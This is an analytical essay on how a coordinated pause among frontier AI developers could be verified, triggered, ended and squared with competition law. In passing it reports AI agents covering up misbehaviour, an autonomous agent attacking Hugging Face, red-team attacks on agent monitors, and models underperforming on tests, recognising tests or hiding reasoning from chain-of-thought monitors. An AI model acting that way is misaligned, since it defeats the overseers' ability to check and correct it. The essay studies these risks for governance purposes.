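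Embedded evaluators are meant to close this gap. Amodei called them the key step in making any pacing promise verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that the company also encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues.

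METR can publish what it finds about risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR may object to them publicly as long as it does not reveal what they cover. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models are off limits. Excluding customer data could make a release blackout harder to check, because the list of who has access to an unreleased model may count as customer data.

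Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest of the company's three tiers and needs permission to publish. Rivals could not rely on an evaluator in that position, because the company could withhold the finding they needed.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. This is a fair criticism of METR's general task, which covers the company's risks, incidents and safety practices. During a blackout, the same six people could concentrate on a much narrower question, such as whether anyone had used a certain model for research between two dates.

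Compliance checks would depend on the company's records, which may have unintentional gaps. METR's *Updates* list two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's AI agents and found new weaknesses. METR also warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. An agent could therefore break a blackout without the company knowing, and leave records that show no breach.

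Independence is another concern, because the companies choose who evaluates them. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models. It has still criticised these companies. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In a joint blackout, companies would probably want a say in who inspects their rivals.

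### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up is the best test so far of deep access. It ran from August 12 to October 29, before the six employees' arrangement was in place for most of that time, and Anthropic treats the two as separate. Mowshowitz reproduces METR's summary of the data it could see:

- test scores for internal models;
- the history of improvements in pretraining and reinforcement learning;
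- the computing power used for training;
- spending on AI agents;
- staff numbers, and who had contributed to which advances;
- internal surveys and documents.

METR also held about 15 interviews, which by agreement excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic considered relevant information too sensitive to provide.

METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's own index of test scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but called that figure very uncertain. Staff had estimated in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very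 weak evidence.

Deep access gave METR information that the public did not have. Anthropic published an estimated speed-up of 1.7 times alongside its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's estimate was higher because it included unreleased models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration".

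Readers could check very little of this themselves. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, which the company heavily redacted, including the analysis of what might slow progress. A table in the public version shows which key evidence METR could and could not discuss, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to trust its judgment more than would be ideal.

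Checking a blackout would be easier in one way than what METR did, because whether a model ran on a given day is a simpler question. METR had to work out how much faster research had become and why, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in. But METR also had Anthropic's cooperation. The two employees it worked with most closely met its staff often and spent a lot of time collecting data for it. The assessment therefore shows what outsiders can learn with a company's help, but it is much weaker evidence that they could catch an uncooperative company breaking a blackout.

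### Large training runs

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a small number of factories. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start checking these chips immediately with simple methods. Each party would declare how many AI chips it has and where they are. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave, so a party would have to hide chips in order to cheat.

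*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests looking for undeclared sites by combining satellite and aerial images, including infrared ones, with news reports and social media posts about construction. Inspectors would then visit any suspicious site. Scher and Thiergart have more confidence in tracking chips from the factory, because a hidden data centre may be hard to find and developers can increasingly train one model across several sites. New secret sites are probably a minor worry in a blackout of a few weeks among American companies, since nobody could build a large data centre in that time.

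Counting chips does not show how they are used, so Scher and Thiergart propose that each data centre record every job its chips run. Inspectors would verify as many of the entries as they can, and the operator would then have to show that the unverified chip time is not enough for a forbidden training run.

The limit on training determines how complete the records must be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes prohibiting any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and requiring approval and monitoring above 10^22. The limit is very strict because Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a halt that might last decades. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the 10^24 limit.

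Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100 in training. Ten thousand such chips could perform about 1.5 × 10^25 operations in six weeks. The table shows how much of a data centre's chip time inspectors could leave unverified and still rule out a run above the limit.

| Limit on operations during the six weeks | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
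|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 6.9% | 0.7% |
| 10^25 | 69% | 6.9% |
| 10^26 | All of it | 69% |

Data centres that are larger or have newer, faster chips need more complete records. If a company has several data centres, inspectors have to add up the unverified time across all of them. The limit should also apply to work done during the blackout rather than to the finished model. Otherwise, a run that began in the fifth week would stay under the limit until the blackout ended.

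Verifying the entries is the hardest part. An inspector could repeat a sample of the declared jobs and check whether the results match, but rival states would need a data centre that both trusted not to leak their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve. Measuring the chips' power draw is less intrusive, but it probably cannot reliably distinguish training from other work if the operator wants to hide the training. Telling them apart becomes more feasible if inspectors can temporarily examine the code and learn what each kind of job normally looks like.

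Another approach is to make large training runs impractical. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange enormous amounts of data to update its weights, while chips serving customers mainly need to receive and send text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code, although inspectors would have to monitor the connections.

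This would suit the AI Futures Project's proposal to let developers run only existing models for outside customers. It would be less effective against smaller jobs that fit within one group. Scher and Thiergart also focused on pretraining, and warned that later agreements might have to cover the stages after it. A blackout on training would have to cover those stages from the start.

Among American companies, embedded evaluators could check large training runs sooner than any of these systems could. METR has already examined Anthropic's figures for training compute. An evaluator could compare such figures with the list of running jobs, electricity bills and chip purchases, so a company that falsified one record would have to falsify the others to match. But this requires the company's consent, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States giving the other side's evaluators such access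 at present.

### Guarantees built into the chips

Hardware could eventually replace some of this access. One proposal would establish a chip's location by having it exchange signals with servers around the world. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the method fails if anyone extracts that key.

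Aarne and Petrie examine a more ambitious design, in which a separate guarantee processor sits beside each AI chip in an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it. For example, the processor could save samples of the chip's memory and compare them with the job the owner had declared. An outsider would learn whether the two matched without seeing the model. Designs of this kind are still proposals, but Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

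Each side would also have to trust that the device contained no hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency had deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rivals design the device together, or that each supplies its own processor and the device locks if the two disagree. An international body would watch the factories and test a random sample of finished devices in detail. If it tested one in every thousand, the chance of picking at least one of *n* compromised devices would be:

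1 − 0.999^n

The chance of detection by sampling is only about 10% for 100 compromised devices, but 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. Sampling therefore protects reasonably well against a secret training run, which needs many chips, but offers little protection against the theft of a model, which may take only one compromised device. None of this could be ready for a blackout in the next few months.

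### Small experiments and new algorithms

Small experiments may use too few chips to be detected, and devising a better algorithm may require none. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and five years to reach 10^24. The limit would therefore prevent large runs at unmonitored sites but allow many small tests. Because algorithms could still improve, the group would also outlaw some research.

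The only good evidence of forbidden research may be what the people doing it know. An employee who learns of a breach could report it to a body named in the agreement, or inspectors could question staff in private. To hide a breach, the company would have to keep everyone involved silent. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective for many kinds of claim, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that whistleblowing could work even if a developer split its work among relatively small groups of chips.

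Both methods are available now, but employees who report a breach need protection from dismissal and lawsuits. Employees may be willing to come forward, since 1,171 of them at frontier companies signed the July statement in favour of being able to slow down. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. Its doubts about staff surveys matter less here, because employees can report whether they used a model last week much more reliably than how much faster it made them work.

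Whistleblowing will become less useful if AI agents do more of the research, because fewer people will know about each project. Scher and Thiergart suggest training AI systems to refuse to break international agreements, which they think is probably feasible for current models after a few years of work. Training future models to do this may be as hard as alignment. Until then, a short blackout would be easier to trust if it exempted small experiments, because nobody could check a ban on them and it would mostly restrain honest companies.

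### Trade secrets

The data that would prove a company had kept its promise can also help its competitors. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report. McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This argument has some force, because a report meant to support slower development would be counterproductive if it helped other laboratories speed up.

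Redaction is also convenient for the company. CNA cites a Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open. Readers cannot tell whether a redaction protects a research method or hides something embarrassing, so METR's right to object in public is valuable.

Earlier reviews involved less secrecy. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a 2025 report on sabotage by its models, so METR could see what was being withheld from the public. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that no company had redacted anything important to the report's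 conclusions, except where the report said otherwise.

Checking a blackout requires less disclosure than studying why research is speeding up. The evaluator could see the full records, while rivals would receive only a short statement of whether the company had used a given model for research. A government or an agreed arbitrator could see the evidence if someone disputed the result. Mowshowitz similarly suggests that Congress ask to see the unredacted text of METR's report.

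An evaluator that works for several rivals would hold secrets from all of them, making it an obvious target for spies. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but companies would be right to ask about its security before giving it more access.

### Noticing a breach and proving it

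Someone can detect a breach without being able to prove it to anyone else. Hugging Face knew in July that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but could not identify whose system it was. Similarly, an inspector who finds unexplained chip time cannot tell from that alone whether the company ran forbidden training or kept poor records of permitted work. The inspector has to ask for an explanation, check it against other records and then persuade companies that cannot see those records.

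The uncertainty in METR's findings shows how hard compliance can be to check. Suppose an agreement had forbidden Anthropic to improve its models more than 1.5 times as fast as before October 2025. METR's best estimate, about twice the earlier speed, would suggest a breach, but METR said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that METR's staff disagreed to some extent. Anthropic could have denied the breach, and nobody could have proved it wrong from the published evidence.

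An agreement should forbid things that inspectors can count, such as releases, uses of a named model or chip-hours spent on training. It should also protect the evidence. If each company gave an independent party cryptographic hashes of its logs every day, it could not rewrite them undetected after an accusation. The parties could agree in advance that refusing an evaluator access to an agreed record counts as a breach, since proving a refusal is much easier than proving what the record would have shown.

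### Whether a check could finish in time

METR spent eleven weeks on its assessment and published the results a week later. If a six-week blackout had begun the day METR started work, it would have ended on September 23, five weeks before the assessment did. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident took about five weeks to reach the public. Discovery after two or three months may come too late to deter a company that gains a lot from cheating.

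Evaluators could do most of the slow work before the blackout, such as learning how each company keeps its records, listing its chips and unreleased models, and agreeing on who would see what. During the blackout they would only have to look for changes, and could report daily or weekly. The four-company exercise, whose assessment window ran from February 16 to March 16, suggests that one organisation can examine several rivals over the same month.

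So far only Anthropic is known to have given outsiders access on these terms. OpenAI has promised similar access. UA.News reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing a White House agreement on independent evaluations, but such evaluations need not involve access like METR's. Even at Anthropic, 33 days passed between Amodei's promise of embedded evaluators on September 12 and the announcement of METR's access on October 15. Companies that began negotiating access only after an accident could easily still be negotiating when the blackout ended.

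## What would start and end a blackout

Companies that had arranged inspections in advance would still have to agree on when to stop and when to resume. They could stop on a set date, after an accident, or when a model reached a certain level of capability.

### Starting on a date

Nobody can dispute whether an agreed date has arrived. Companies can manipulate the date only while negotiating it, when each will push for one that suits its own training schedule.

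A blackout with a fixed date would start whether or not there was any danger. A six-week blackout once a year covers about 12% of the year, so an accident that could happen on any day has roughly a one in nine chance of falling inside it. This matters less if the purpose is to rehearse or to repair software, which people can plan for. A fixed date also causes the worst rush to finish models beforehand.

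### Starting after an incident

Nobody knows when an accident will happen, so companies cannot rush to finish work before it. They could still hurry out a release between the accident and the decision to stop, which is a reason to decide within days.

The agreement has to define what counts as an incident. Anthropic studied more than a billion decisions by its AI agents and found that its monitors had blocked about one in 47,000, Infobae reported. That is over 20,000 blocked decisions at one company, so if each counted as an incident, the blackout would never end. But a definition based on damage could exclude a serious warning such as the Hugging Face attack, which Amodei says did little tangible harm, according to NDTV Profit.

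An alarm can also come late. The writer Jasmine Sun recalled on ChinaTalk that people had noticed the Hugging Face attack by mid-August, but that it "wasn't huge yet" and later reports showed it was much worse. A panel deciding in July whether to stop the whole industry might reasonably have said no.

The company that has an accident usually controls the evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that staff saw during limited internal use of a new model and that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access to the model and restored some of it before publishing this account on July 20, so its rivals had no chance to respond while the problem was still open.

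A joint blackout might make companies more willing to report accidents, because the company that reports one would no longer be the only one to stop. A company about to release its best model would still have a strong reason to call an accident a minor fault, and a company that had fallen behind would be tempted to report something trivial to force the leader to stop. An outside evaluator should therefore decide how serious each incident is. The White House has taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomes. The hotline could carry warnings between the two countries, but only if the government concerned chose to send them.

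### Starting at a level of capability

A capability trigger is meant to stop companies before an accident. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". He wrote this three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, he suggested using pretraining loss as part of the test for when developers should stop.

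A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The model's overall loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over *N* tokens of text that it did not see in training:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

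A model's loss is lower when its predictions are better. If it gives two successive tokens probabilities of one half and one quarter, its losses are 0.69 and 1.39, and the average is 1.04.

OpenAI measures loss on its own computer code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of 37%. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 (a probability of 47%) began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

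Pachocki proposes common limits, based on loss "and other measurements", that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also did not say how anyone would measure the milestone or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

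Developers may not have long to settle this. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the recent one. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it had little unseen code to test on.

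Companies also cannot yet compare their losses directly, because they divide text into tokens differently. If two models both have a loss of 0.9 per token, but the first averages three bytes per token and the second four, the second is better because it covers more text for the same loss. Dividing the loss by the average token length corrects for this, giving 0.30 per byte for the first model and 0.225 for the second. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested a measure of this kind. Microsoft's own model, MAI-2 Base, uses the same tokens as OpenAI's, and with OpenAI's permission Microsoft tested it on the same code, where it scored 0.819. A direct comparison is therefore possible, but the companies would need a shared test that none of them had trained on.

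### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan answered on December 4. He compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. IT之家 lists the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

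If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, whose capability score was 12 points higher. Any loss limit that stopped o3 would also have stopped GPT-4.5. A limit of 145 on the capability score would have stopped only o3.

The scores differ because of the reinforcement learning that taught o1 and o3 to reason. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as writing that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A model with a low loss is probably capable, but a model with a higher loss may be capable too. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had already warned that laws built around the scale of pretraining would fit poorly once companies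 turned to reasoning.

Kaplan warns that developers could shift towards riskier reinforcement learning, and that they could also manipulate the loss figure. Companies normally try to lower the loss, but a limit would give them a reason to keep it high. A developer could leave the kind of code used in the test out of pretraining, then teach the model to program later.

Kaplan does call loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he published Anthropic's loss curve in return for OpenAI's. Loss also has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because loss falls when developers find more efficient methods. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a trigger set at that level would have missed them.

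Kaplan's figures show that a limit on loss alone would not work, but Pachocki asked for other measurements as well and listed his own measure's failure to count reasoning as a weakness. GPT-4.5 may also be a poor example of a false alarm. If OpenAI had given it the same reinforcement learning as o3, the result would probably have been stronger than either model. An agreement could set limits on both loss, which warns of what a developer could soon build, and capability scores, which describe existing models. Work would stop when either one passed its limit.

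### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan would use a capability score measured after all training is finished, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the figures for unreleased models, and each company would observe a waiting period.

These measures are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. If the limit were 155, a rule based on the best estimate would let the model through and might miss a real danger, while one based on the top of the range would stop it, perhaps unnecessarily. An unnecessary blackout is probably the less harmful mistake if it lasts a few weeks, but it might not be if it lasts a year.

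Estimates of how much AI speeds up research are even less stable. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in September, and METR estimated about 1.9 times some six weeks later. A trigger set at 1.8 times would have gone off only after METR had counted Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that the company seemed to have crossed it.

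A company near a threshold would have reason to test an unfinished version, delay the official test, or make the model underperform. Amodei thinks limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research are easier to get round than tests of behaviour. That may be right, but it assumes the model behaves normally during tests.

Whether companies rush towards a threshold depends on whether it stops only the company that reaches it or all of them. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan, each developer would apply the limits to itself. If the threshold were a loss of 0.70, and the leader reached it in March and a rival in June, the leader would wait alone for three months while the rival caught up. In a coordinated blackout, everyone would stop in March. That would preserve the lead, but the rival would have to stop because of another company's model, so it would hurry to finish whatever it could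 before the leader reached the threshold.

Developers still seem far from agreeing on a number. In October, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would find out how hard it is to get every developer to agree. An incident is therefore probably the more workable trigger for a first blackout.

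### Ending on a date or on a condition

With a fixed end date, nobody has to decide when the blackout should end, and companies can plan around it. But the date may come too soon. If developers had stopped for four weeks when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, they would have restarted before METR published its findings. A company can also wait for the date without fixing anything.

A condition avoids this, but the companies may never meet it. Pachocki's milestone, for example, requires better monitors, which are a research result that nobody can schedule. Monitoring may even be getting harder. Kaplan accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and reports that Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what its chain of thought contains. He still thinks developers can catch particular kinds of misconduct, such as tampering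 with a test, if they strengthen their monitoring models in step with the models they monitor. If companies had not met the milestone after a year, they would probably weaken it or leave the agreement.

A safety test can help show which of two models is safer, but it is much harder to say what score is safe enough to end a blackout. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is meant to check. They respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers, who had expected models to behave better when they knew someone was testing them. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use.

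On Anthropic's automated measure of misalignment, where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. If the pass mark were 2.7, only Fable 5.2 would pass. It may be the best behaved of the four, or the best at recognising when it is being tested. Kaplan warns that this awareness complicates the results.

The end of a blackout is easier to judge if it depends on a list of finished work. After the failures of its long-running model, OpenAI wrote new tests, added monitors that follow a whole series of actions, and gave users more control before it restored limited access. An evaluator could confirm each of these steps, which would show that the company had used the pause to work on safety, though not that the model was safe.

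### A combined rule

An agreement could combine a date with a condition. With numbers chosen only for illustration, it might work like this:

1. The blackout lasts six weeks by default.
2. It can end after two weeks if a named body confirms that every company has finished the work listed at the start.
3. In the fifth week, the five members of that body vote on whether to add three weeks. An extension needs four votes.
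4. They can extend it twice, so the longest possible blackout is twelve weeks.
5. When it ends, any company that has not finished its own list stays stopped, and the others resume.

The number of votes required to extend a blackout greatly affects the chance of an extension. Suppose each of five members is 70% likely to favour an extension and decides independently. The extension passes 17% of the time if the rule requires all five votes, 53% if it requires four, and 84% if it requires three. In practice the members would influence one another, but a unanimity rule would still let one impatient member end the blackout.

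Under this rule, the blackout ends by default in week six if the members cannot agree. If ending it required a vote instead, a deadlock would prolong it, which would be safer after a grave accident but would discourage companies from joining. The twelve-week maximum could also end the blackout before the danger is resolved. Amodei's checkpoints have no time limit, so a model that reached a set level of capability could not advance until its developer had produced evidence of particular safety properties.

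### Who decides

The companies know the most about their models but have the most to gain from the result of a vote on restarting. A company that was behind might vote to keep the leader waiting, and if all of them were losing money, they might all vote to restart. They can test one another's work. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results, which OpenAI called the first exercise of its kind. But they tested only models that were already public, and neither company's right to continue depended on the outcome.

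An evaluator such as METR is more independent. ChinaTalk refers to METR's "monopoly on trust", which is a compliment. But the monopoly is also a weakness, because the same small group would investigate the accident and then rule on its own findings. ChinaTalk's guests also discussed jury duty for AI researchers. A panel chosen at random would be harder to lobby in advance, although many qualified people work for the companies or own shares in them.

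A government agency could enforce its decision. According to Freedom Bunker, Le Pogam objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. The Commerce Department's June order gives this objection some weight because it was based on undefined concerns. Publishing the agency's criteria and giving written reasons for its decisions would partly address the objection.

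The best arrangement is probably for evaluators to establish the facts and for a separate panel that includes members from outside the industry to vote on whether to start or end a blackout. No company should vote on its own case. The parties should name the panel before anything has happened, because after an accident each company will know which candidates would favour it.

### Restarting together or one at a time

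If all the companies restart on the same day, none gains a lead by being reviewed first. But either the slowest company holds up the rest, or it restarts with its problems unsolved. A company also gains nothing by finishing its safety work early.

A staggered restart rewards good work, because each company resumes when it passes its review. It also gives the reviewers a lot of power over the competition. If they cleared four companies two weeks apart, the last would restart six weeks after the first, a serious loss among such close rivals. Companies would press for quick reviews, and a shortage of reviewers could determine which company took the lead.

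Developers could instead resume training together but release their new models perhaps a week or two apart, so that software maintainers face only one at a time. The extra delay might do little to help Chinese developers catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. Holding back American releases would therefore probably leave the gap about the same. Limits on computing power or AI-assisted research, however, would reduce the American lead.

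## Competition law and the forms an agreement could take

A written agreement on when to stop, how to check compliance and when to restart would make a blackout more reliable. It would also give a prosecutor much of the evidence needed to show that the companies had broken competition law. Competition law is based on the idea that customers do best when rivals try to outdo one another, and companies that agree to hold back their products temporarily stop doing that.

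### The American rule

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal in themselves (*per se*), and courts will not hear a justification for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

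Suppose four developers agree to release no new models for 30 days. If a court treats the agreement as illegal in itself, the plaintiff only has to prove that it existed. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must also show that the agreement harmed competition. The developers can respond by showing the agreement's benefits, and the court will ask whether a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefits.

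The Justice Department can prosecute companies and their managers, and the managers face up to ten years in prison. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state governments and private parties can also sue. A private plaintiff who wins collects three times the loss, so if the delay cost customers $200 million, the developers would owe them $600 million.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) uses two Supreme Court cases to predict how a court would treat a joint stop. In one of them, *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the body that runs American college sport had limited how many football games universities could show on television. The Court said that limits on output are ordinarily illegal in themselves, but it applied the rule of reason because college teams cannot play at all unless they agree on some things, such as the size of the field. The NCAA lost even under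 that test. AI developers would find it hard to persuade a court to use the rule of reason, because each can build and sell a model without agreeing on anything with the others.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The main argument for a blackout, that competition pushes companies to release dangerous models, is uncomfortably similar.

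Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about frontier AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the companies. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who did not hire the engineer, so the two cases differ mainly in scale. The developers' better argument may be that their stop was narrow. The engineers' ban had no end date and protected their fees, whereas a 30-day stop after an accident would cost the participants sales. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, nevertheless concludes that no safety justification is likely to save an agreement that a court sees as purely a limit on output.

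### From separate pauses to a formal pact

The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines a scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in 2023, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

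A company that decides for itself whether to pause faces little risk, because section 1 applies only to agreements. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that rivals do not break the law merely by behaving alike. Public announcements can still create risk. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, after its chief executive told investors on a call the terms on which it would end a price war, even though no rival had accepted them. A public promise to stop if the others do, like the one Anthropic made in June, could look like a similar invitation to rivals.

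The risk is higher if every developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests all their models and tells every developer to pause when any one model fails. The developers make no direct promises to one another, but one company's failed test still keeps another company's product off the market. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would at least give the companies an argument for having the agreement judged under the rule of reason.

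That argument would be weaker if the auditor seemed close to one of the companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. A rival's lawyers would raise both facts, though neither shows that an evaluation was biased.

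A formal pact among the developers carries the greatest legal risk. As Felstead observes, the terms that would make it work, such as firm commitments, notices, checks and penalties, would also prove that an agreement existed. These terms may also be useless, because courts generally refuse to enforce a promise to break competition law, and a company that cheated could argue that the pact had been illegal from the start.

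OpenAI's founding charter shows how easily a company can go from acting alone to making an agreement with a rival. In it, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any careful project that gets close to building human-level AI first. Felstead argues that OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent, which would create an agreement.

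In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research. It requires courts to judge research ventures by the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss, instead of three times the loss, for ventures that notify the government. Developers could probably use it to design safety tests together. But it excludes agreements that restrict how participants market or distribute their products, so it would not cover a blackout on releases. Felstead suggests that Congress add an exception for safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

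A release blackout is the easiest kind to check and probably the hardest to defend in court, since it directly limits what customers can buy. A joint limit on training or internal use affects customers less directly, but two cases against carmakers show that it would also carry legal risk.

### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment". It also covers concerted practices, in which companies knowingly cooperate instead of competing, even without a formal agreement. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and a forbidden agreement is void.

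The article allows an exception if an agreement meets four conditions. A developer defending a 30-day blackout would have to show that:

1. it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, for example by making models safer;
2. customers get a fair share of the benefit;
3. the restriction is indispensable;
4. it does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

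The third condition would be difficult to meet because each company can test its own models for as long as it likes. The companies would have to prove that none of them would wait without the others. The fourth is a problem for any effective blackout, which has to include every leading developer, although the developers would still compete with their existing models.

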